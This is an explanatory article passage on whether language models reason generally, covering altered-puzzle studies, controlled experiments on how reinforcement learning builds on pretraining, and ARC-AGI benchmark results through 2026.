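The other reasoning model in the study, a version of Llama that Nvidia had trained further, also scored 100% throughout. Changes that didn't affect the scoring, such as awarding ice creams instead of points, made little difference on average. The weaker models therefore had the most trouble when a familiar event had an unfamiliar consequence.

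Stating the new rule was enough for the two reasoning models to get perfect scores, as the coverage account predicts. But the task is very easy, so these scores can't show whether the altered version was harder for them.

Most models did worse when given three solved examples. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 88% when misses scored, and Gemma 2 from 48% to 7%. Albright and colleagues suspect that the models weren't used to the format of the examples, but say they don't know. The test with examples was also harder, because they drew every question from the half that models had most often got wrong. That probably explains some of the drop for the weaker models, but it explains less for DeepSeek-R1, which had made no mistakes without examples.

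### Changing a familiar puzzle

Changing only the numbers in a question can also have a large effect. Suppose Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on this question with four different pairs of numbers. GPT-4o, the best model in the main comparison, averaged 65% correct. Claude 3 Opus scored 43%, and most models scored below 20%.

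The averages combine very different results. GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. Each version got 60 trials, so chance can't explain the difference. Adding one to the number of sisters solves both versions. When models failed, they usually repeated the number of sisters in the question, which leaves Alice out. Taking the most common of many answers wouldn't help on the hard versions, because that answer was wrong.

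In these experiments, the altered problem was about as hard as the original. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues made the altered problems much easier than the originals. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the original problems is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero,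 and so would the difference between them. That is possible only if two of the starting counts differ by a multiple of three, but the differences are two, two and four.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

Every model did worse on the easy versions:

| Model | 97 famous puzzles | 97 unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
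| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 gave the right answer for a poor reason. It went through the original puzzle's argument about multiples of three, found that the argument no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that a single colour must be possible. Its answer left out the simple solution of pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

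### Missing reasoning or a strong habit

A model could fail an unpuzzle because it can't work out the answer, or because the wording triggers a memorised solution before it tries. People sometimes make the second kind of mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, many people say two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in new words with the same logic, to test whether models fail because they can't reason about the problem or because familiar wording misleads them. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, they both switch to the third team. A model should do better on the new version if the wording was misleading it, and fail both versions if it can't reason about the problem.

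| Model | 64 famous puzzles | Unpuzzles | Unpuzzles in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models that took this test did better with the new words, so habit caused some of the failures, though by this measure only a minority. o1 had failed 50% of the unpuzzles, and the new wording raised its score by 9 points, so about four fifths of its failures remained. For the other models in the table, between 72% and 82% of failures remained.

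The models' written solutions suggest that habit plays a much larger role. Malek and colleagues checked them for assumptions or steps that belonged to the famous puzzle but not to the easy one. The model o1 got 39 of the 97 unpuzzles wrong, and 32 of those wrong solutions contained such material. That is about four in five, and the proportion was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Of o1's 32 solutions, 22 followed the famous puzzle's solution almost exactly.

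The estimate from rewording is probably a lower bound. A puzzle about football fans who convert in pairs is still a lot like the famous one about chameleons, so a model may recognise it, and rewording would then remove only part of the habit. The estimate from leftover steps is probably an upper bound, because a solution can contain a leftover step that didn't cause the error.

The controls in the Alice study point to a different cause. Nezhurina and colleagues kept the family the same and changed only the question. When they asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question, most models were right nearly every time, including Command R+, which had never solved the original. Models also did well when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has. So the models could follow family relations, add small numbers and account for Alice being a girl.

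But neither control tests the tricky step in the original problem, which is to see the family from the brother's side and count Alice as one of his sisters. A model can count the girls without this step, and it can give the number of brothers by repeating a number from the question. The control results are therefore consistent with a model that has every ability the problem requires except this one. GPT-4 could take this step at least some of the time, since its correct answers usually came with correct reasoning. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" also raised scores on average. Models therefore seem more likely to have used this ability unreliably than to have lacked it. The problem is also not an altered version of a famous one, so the models were not misled by a familiar original.

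Wu and colleagues found a more general habit when they gave models logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The answer doesn't depend on whether the premises are true, but all the models were more accurate when they were true. The models also did better when a conclusion they believed followed from the premises, or when one they didn't believe didn't follow.

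In the football test, a model that sticks to normal scoring names the team that would usually have won, so it is right only when the game is a tie. If each of the ten shots is equally likely to hit or miss, 252 of the 1,024 possible games are ties, so such a model would score about 25%. Gemma 2's fall from 81% to 48% might mean that it often used normal scoring, or that it lost track of the game. Albright and colleagues found that models were less certain when they were wrong, and concluded that this doesn't establish a bias towards the real world. Counting how many wrong answers named the usual winner would be a better test of that bias.

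Both explanations have trouble accounting for a model's strong habit of giving a famous puzzle's usual answer when the puzzle has been changed. In Gans's model of the coverage account, knowing the answer to a nearby task always helps. But models do worse on an unpuzzle, an easy version of a famous puzzle, than on the same problem in unfamiliar words, even though the unpuzzle is about as close as possible to a problem they know well. A supporter of the coverage account could reply that the training data had too many copies of the famous puzzles and too few near-copies with different answers. Developers could test this by training a model on some puzzles together with their easy versions. If the reply is right, the model should also stop making this mistake on easy versions of other famous puzzles. If it improves only on the ones it practised, the problem is probably in how it reads and reasons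 about a question.

Supporters of the missing-reasoning account have to explain why new words help at all when the logic is unchanged. They can reasonably say that general reasoning includes noticing when a usual solution doesn't apply. But in that case the model lacks the ability to check whether a method fits, which is a much narrower weakness than being unable to solve new problems.

The newer models in these tests had less of this problem. On the 64 puzzles, o3 was the only model that did no worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals, although it still did 13 points worse on the full set of 97. Longer reasoning probably helps, because it gives a model more chances to detect that the usual solution doesn't fit, but it doesn't make models fully reliable. When Nezhurina and colleagues gave o1-preview a harder puzzle about two groups of coworkers who share one member, the model's accuracy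 ranged from below 60% to above 80% depending on a single number in the question.

The newest models with published scores in these studies date from 2025, and today's are much stronger. Other tests of simple questions, such as SimpleBench, include scores for later models. Li and colleagues' set of paired everyday scenarios is the closest recent equivalent to an unpuzzle. In those scenarios, even Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes acted on a requirement that no longer applied.

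Even o3 failed a fifth of the easy problems when they were reworded, so the famous wording couldn't have misled it. Malek and colleagues couldn't tell why it failed, because o3 often gave only its final answer.

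## Whether trained skills transfer: experiments with controlled training data

Even if o3 had written out all of its reasoning, nobody outside OpenAI could have checked which similar puzzles it had been trained on. The same uncertainty affects almost every test of a commercial model.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves, so that they know everything the model has seen. They can also train a second copy on data that differs in one respect, such as the number of easy examples, and attribute any large difference in results to that change. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used this method to find out how much of a task pretraining has to cover before RL can teach the rest.

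### Word problems about zoos and schools

Their models have 100 million parameters, a sixtieth as many as GPT-J, and were trained only on arithmetic word problems. A program writes each problem in three stages. It first draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and the arrows show which quantities depend on which others. It then chooses the numbers, and finally turns the graph into a story about, say, zoo animals or schools. For example, Westhaven might have three high schools, the same number of elementary schools and two medical schools, and the model has to calculate how many schools there are in total. The text doesn't always include the fact that the total is the sum of the three kinds, so the model has to work out some steps itself.

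The researchers can therefore control a problem's depth (the number of arithmetic operations) separately from its setting (the story around them). The same graph can describe animals or schools, so changing the setting doesn't change the arithmetic.

They report pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@128, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 128 attempts. An attempt succeeds only if every step and the final answer are correct, which rules out most lucky guesses.

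If a model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@128 comes closer to measuring whether it can solve the problem at all.

### Longer problems

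In the depth experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, it could solve nearly all problems of that depth, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Next they trained copies of the model with RL on about 200,000 problems each, using a different range of depths for each copy. The copies learned only from rewards for their own attempts, without worked solutions.

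On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, so the models only became more reliable at problems they could already solve. The copy trained with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretrained range, improved its pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were in neither its pretraining nor its RL data. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. For copies trained with RL on problems with 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations, reward soon stopped rising.

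The reason lies in how this kind of RL works, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell out. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

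Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A model therefore learns most from problems it sometimes solves.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a very simple network. The network is given two chains of arrows and a starting point on one of them, and is rewarded only for naming the end of that chain. If enough of the training problems start close to the end, the network learns to follow the arrows one at a time, and this method also works on longer chains. Without those easy problems, learning becomes infeasibly slow as the chains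 get longer.

### A new setting

For the experiment on settings, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models on zoo problems of every depth from 2 to 20 operations, but included only the simplest school problems, with two operations. They varied the share of school problems in the pretraining data. In the main experiment, half of the RL problems were about schools, at all depths. Two further experiments changed the share of school problems in RL or the depth of the school problems in pretraining.

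| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | RL failed to carry the skill over |
| 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | RL failed to carry the skill over |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Large gains, even at 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 rose by more than 76 points |
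| 0.1%, from 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

When simple school problems made up 1% of its training data, the model learned to solve long school problems without having seen a worked solution to one. It had learned long calculations from zoo problems and school vocabulary from the easy school problems, and it learned to combine the two during RL. But when RL included almost no school problems, the improvement was mostly limited to zoo problems.

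That result may help explain why a model can do research mathematics and still fail at errands. Text about errands is mostly simple, like the school problems, and RL probably includes few errands. In the small model, this combination produced a skill that didn't carry over. If the comparison holds, including some errands in RL should help a lot. The last row of the table suggests that adding a small number of fully reasoned errands to the pretraining text would also help.

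One percent of the pretraining data is a large number of examples. The data contained 10 billion tokens, and no problem could be longer than 2,048 tokens, so even at 0.1% the model had seen at least 4,800 easy school problems, and probably many more because easy problems are short. That wasn't enough, whereas a person who can solve the zoo problems would need perhaps one school problem to see that the same arithmetic applies.

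This favours the view that models lack general reasoning, although the comparison with a person is unfair. The model was trained only on these problems, so it had to learn the words for schools from scratch, while a person already knows what a school is.

### Pieces and combinations

The results support part of each explanation. As the coverage account predicts, the pretraining data had to include the basic pieces, including simple examples from each setting, but it did not need to include the particular combinations. The model solved longer chains of operations than any it had seen, and it solved long problems in a setting where the pretraining data contained only short ones. A model that could only adjust solved examples would have had trouble with both. For combinations of 11 or more operations, its correct solutions to school problems also differed more in structure from the zoo problems.

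Other experiments show that models can't always combine skills they have learned separately. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model learned two operations from pretraining problems that each used only one. It scored 0% on problems that required one operation after the other, and RL didn't help. When pretraining also included a few problems that combined the two, RL improved performance on that type of problem.

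Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found the same pattern in three small language models. Models that could reliably carry out every step sometimes gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution for RL to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for RL to start helping.

These findings are compatible with the zoo and school experiments, because a problem with ten operations is already a combination. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's model was trained on millions of examples of steps feeding into other steps before it had to build longer chains. So a model needs examples of combining things, but not of every combination.

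The difficulty of a new combination of skills also depends on how the steps fit together, not just on how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on and expressions of new shapes. But it learned expressions that split the work evenly before those with one long branch, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult even when the depth was the same.

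Qu proposes testing, before RL begins, whether a model can do each step when someone else has arranged the steps, and whether it ever produces a complete solution. By this test, GPT-5 was a good candidate for learning to answer the car-wash question through RL, because it knew the relevant facts and chose "drive" in seven of Wunderlich's ten runs. The 33 models that never chose "drive" are harder to classify, because a model that is right 5% of the time would still fail all ten runs in 60% of cases. Rewarding "drive" might only teach a model to say "drive" more often.

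### Whether RL adds ability or sharpens it

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, developers can't use it to fill gaps that pretraining left. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RL is limited in this way. It compares models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. (This Yue is Yang Yue of Tsinghua University, not Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon, who worked on the zoo and school experiments.)

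With one attempt per problem, the models with RL did better, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than the same model after RL. In another test, RL raised the model's average accuracy on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of them it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

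A model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the pretrained model had solved. At least one solution was valid for 24 of the 25 problems. They have weaker evidence for the stronger claim that RL models use only reasoning the pretrained model could already produce. That evidence includes the probability the pretrained model assigned to the RL model's solutions, which they checked on only two problems.

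A more recent experiment shows that most of the gain from RL can come from changing a small share of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. RL had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the pretrained model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed, they used the RL model's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the gain from RL.

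Starting each solution with "Alright", as the RL model does, gave about a third of the gain by itself. The RL model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. RL seems to have taught the model which choice to make at particular moments. Claude had a similar weakness on Sotala's sliding puzzle, where it knew a suitable method but didn't choose it.

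With 256 attempts, the pretrained model and the RL model each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the RL model, though its lead over the pretrained model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say this doesn't show that RL creates new lines of reasoning.

Cai and colleagues got past the limit by combining RL with a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used RL. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The new ability probably came partly from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues found that models gained abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions. Even so, each round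 used only 20 worked solutions, which suggests that some gaps take little data to fill once someone has found them.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the two sides tested different kinds of task. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and code heavily, so RL in these areas mostly improves reliability. Researchers who found new abilities usually chose artificial tasks that pretraining barely covered. The depth experiment produced both results in one model, which is good evidence for this explanation.

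The distinction between new and sharpened abilities may also be less clear than the dispute implies. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new abilities by improving a model's accuracy on sub-tasks it can already solve. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 12% of the time. Pass@128 would rise from almost zero to almost 100%, although the model had learned no new kind of step. Testing with a practical number of attempts can't distinguish a problem the model would never solve from one it solves once in a million attempts.

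### Another meaning of "coverage"

How much RL can achieve therefore depends on how often the pretrained model produces a good answer. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this, in which "coverage" means the probability that a trained model gives to good answers. In the coverage account, the word means how well the training data represents a task. The two can differ, because a model may rarely get a task right even when it is common in the data, or may generalize well enough to do a task the data barely contains.

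For a question *x* and an answer *y*, let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability of that answer in the data and π̂(*y*|*x*) its probability under the model. Their measure for *N* attempts is

Cov(*N*) = the probability that π(*y*|*x*) ÷ π̂(*y*|*x*) is at least *N*,

when the questions and answers come from the data. It is the share of answers that the model is at least *N* times less likely to give than the data would suggest, so a low value is good. Suppose the data gives the correct answer to a question 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.01% of the time. The ratio is 1,000. That answer counts as missed if the model gets 100 attempts but not if it gets 10,000.

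Chen and colleagues prove that a low value on their measure is necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes *N* attempts and a checker picks the best. They also show that their measure can get worse while the average error in predicting text, the usual gauge of pretraining, keeps improving. This average can be low even if the model gives far too little probability to a few valuable answers, so two models that predict text equally well may differ in how much they can gain from RL.

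However, the theory assumes that the training data contains good answers to the task with reasonable probability. The two explanations of uneven skill disagree mainly about tasks for which good answers are rare or absent in the data.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Laboratories use a lot of reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics, but the gains don't always transfer, even to other mathematics problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on the two skills in each of several pairs. The model often scored above 69% on each skill, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed both at once. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

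*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for programs that simulate bouncing objects. After RL, the model could handle harder versions of the simulations and combine features it had learned separately, but it still scored near zero on qualitatively different motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly. The paper suggests that combining skills was easier here than in mathematics because a programmer can join two pieces of code, while a mathematician often needs a new plan.

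In 2025, Maggie Huan, Neubig, Xiang Yue and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics transfer to other subjects. Among more than 20 open models given further training for reasoning, most of those that did well at mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas. The team then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using two methods. The model generalized well to other subjects after RL, but often lost general abilities after training to imitate written solutions. One plausible reason is that RL changes only a few of a model's choices, as in the AIME experiment, and leaves most of its existing knowledge intact.

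In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), several small models got better at real questions that require linking several facts after training on computer-generated puzzles, including some about family relations and made-up worlds. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved partly because it learned to format its answers properly, but the paper attributes the other models' gains to learning how to combine knowledge.

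Training on one subject can improve performance on another, which wouldn't happen if the model had only memorised templates. The benefit seems to depend on what the two tasks share. Linking facts about imaginary families is a lot like linking facts about real people, but proving a theorem has much less in common with noticing that an errand requires the car, which none of these experiments tested.

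### What a network learns about the steps in between

A model might also fail an easy task because training on a harder one never required the easy skill in full. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tested this in networks with about 40,000 parameters. Each network saw a board with four weights in five slots and had to predict what kind of board would come next. The prediction depended only on the total in the first slot and some information from earlier boards.

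After training, a simple classifier could read the first slot's total from the network's internal state on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, whose totals the task did not use, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a version of the game that needed all five totals, the classifier could read each of them on 88–95% of boards.

Even the useful total wasn't exact. The networks' average error was very low, but they still misclassified some boards, nearly all of them close to a cutoff between two categories. In a related experiment, Tsiokos trained networks to output the totals as well. When he also fed those outputs into the part that made the prediction, errors fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17 with the same training data, so missing data can't explain all of the errors. This resembles the language models that had learned a fact but didn't use it, though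 these networks are so small that the resemblance is only suggestive.

### From small models to large ones

There is some evidence that training on shorter combinations also helps larger models with longer ones, as it did in the experiments with 100 million parameters. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first was part of the second. On chains of three problems, the smallest model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, and the largest reached 78%, compared with 58%.

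The limits these studies found are less likely to apply to the best current models. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more RL would change the result. Zhang, Neubig and Yue point to ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for longer and reported large gains on tasks where the pretrained models did badly. Leading laboratories have since used far more RL, and their models have helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. Those models seem unlikely to be limited to solutions that pretraining had already made likely.

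The 1% threshold can't apply to large models either. If a large model needed 1% of its pretraining text to come from each setting, it could handle at most a hundred settings, and today's models handle far more. Either the number of examples matters rather than their share, or a model trained on varied text needs fewer examples of each new setting. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained all their models on 10 billion tokens, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

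Models pretrained on more settings may still need just as many examples to learn a new one. That would fit Michaud and colleagues' assumption that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, and developers would have to go on filling gaps one at a time. If models need fewer examples after training on more settings, then broad training makes them better at learning, which is the ability that Sutskever thinks they lack. Researchers could test this by pretraining models on 5, 50 and 500 settings and counting how many examples of a new setting each model needs.

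## Tests on tasks absent from the training data

People outside a laboratory can test a finished frontier model on a task it can't have practised, even though they can't retrain it on 5, 50 and 500 settings to see whether it learns faster.

### How to make a test new

A test designer can keep the questions secret, write them after the model's training has ended, generate them at random from an enormous number of possibilities, or choose questions that nobody has answered yet. These methods stop a model from copying an answer, but it may still have been trained on similar questions. For example, a model tested on a secret chess problem may have been trained on other chess problems.

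A laboratory can get that practice without seeing the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced Chollet's latest puzzle test, describes a simple method in which a model invents puzzles in the format of the published examples and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. After the model has practiced on millions of invented puzzles, many of the secret test puzzles will closely resemble something in its training. So a designer who calls a task new has to say whether the question, the rule behind it or the whole format is new.

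### The first two versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each of its coloured-grid puzzles gives only a few examples of a hidden rule, and people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one.

For years, making models larger barely raised their ARC scores. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The tested version of o3 had been trained on ARC's public puzzles, but not on the secret test puzzles, which have the same format.

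ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take several steps to apply. People need about five minutes per puzzle. The winner of that year's ARC Prize contest, a small model trained heavily on artificial puzzles, scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

The foundation believes that practice on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the name of the test nor any colours. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Gemini's training data clearly included a lot of ARC material. But knowing the colours doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle, so the match doesn't show how much familiarity raised its score.

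*PotARCin* (2026) tested for shallow skill by checking whether models that solve a puzzle can also do five related tasks with the same rule, such as defining or inverting it. With reasoning set to low effort, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the first version's public training puzzles, but passed all five related tasks only 38–58% of the time.

That result is less damning than it looks, because anyone who has to pass five tests will often fail at least one. GPT-5.4 passed the individual tasks between 74% and 85% of the time. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have passed all five for 34% of puzzles, but it did so for 47%. Its successes therefore tended to fall on the same puzzles, as you would expect if it had properly understood some rules and not others.

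### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, simple physics and characters that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

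The designers used code to check that the games differed. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, making the private games harder and mostly different from the public ones in how they work.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two untrained members of the public, out of about ten who tried, finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

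A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, compared with the median among people who completed the same level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. The paper caps the level score at 115%, although the formula as printed applies the cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last counts five times as much as the first. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Some examples show how this works:

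| What a model does in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes every level as efficiently as the human median | 100% |
| Completes every level with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Matches the human median on three levels, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Matches the human median on the first level, then gets stuck | 6.7% |
| Takes five times as many actions on the first level, then gets stuck | 0.27% |

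ARC Prize stops a run once a model has used five times as many actions on a level as humans did, so the last row is about the lowest score a model can get for completing anything. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. These models rarely got past the first level, which the designers had made easy on purpose, and a more lenient scoring formula would not have changed how many levels they completed.

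The formula also scored ordinary people well below 100%. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best human on each level. It then found that one unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score, and that a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on all but one level could still score below 100%. In April it changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%, which increased scores by about half a percentage point. OpenAI later estimated from ARC's game logs that, even under the new rules, the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

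### Why the first models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model noticed what a control did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one button rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern.

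The models also misidentified the new games as old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game using the incorrect theory that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of this theory on the second level and never recovered.

Ruthenis's template account predicts this behaviour, and models made similar mistakes on the unpuzzles. A reader in May 2026 could reasonably have concluded from this evidence that models had little general reasoning.

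### How much the software lets a model remember

A program called a harness passes each frame of a game to the model and carries out the move the model chooses. ARC's standard harness kept the model's visible replies from earlier turns but discarded its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again before every move. The model also lost access to its oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

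OpenAI changed two general settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old history instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. Much of what had looked like weak reasoning was therefore a lack of memory. But the model still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

Chollet responded that settings available to every customer are fair but software built for the test is not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Such software can raise scores considerably. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games using a harness in which the model writes code to simulate each game and keeps notes. In late July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed another system, Tycho, at 100%.

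Those results are poor evidence of how models handle unfamiliar tasks, because anyone can study the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games and may have been trained on them. Leaving the test's name out of the prompt doesn't solve this, since a model could recognise a game from how it looks and behaves.

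### GPT-6 Astra and later models

The private games are a better test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.2% on July 24. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both with its standard harness and with an adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Scores on the private games rose as follows:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
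|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Memory mattered a great deal. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, far more than with maximum reasoning and the standard harness.

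With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Counting actions is similar to the earlier test that counts the examples needed to learn a new task, and the result goes against the missing-reasoning account. But Astra's best run cost ARC Prize almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempted game.

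However, OpenAI may already have trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize's report doesn't describe the training data. Six months is long enough to generate many small games and train a model on them, and the leading laboratories knew that this test would get attention.

Results from other models give some reason for suspicion. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, a smaller model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Being good at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles clearly didn't make either model good at ARC-AGI-3's games. This fits the foundation's view that models had practised heavily on the puzzle format, but the gap could also arise because the games require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles don't.

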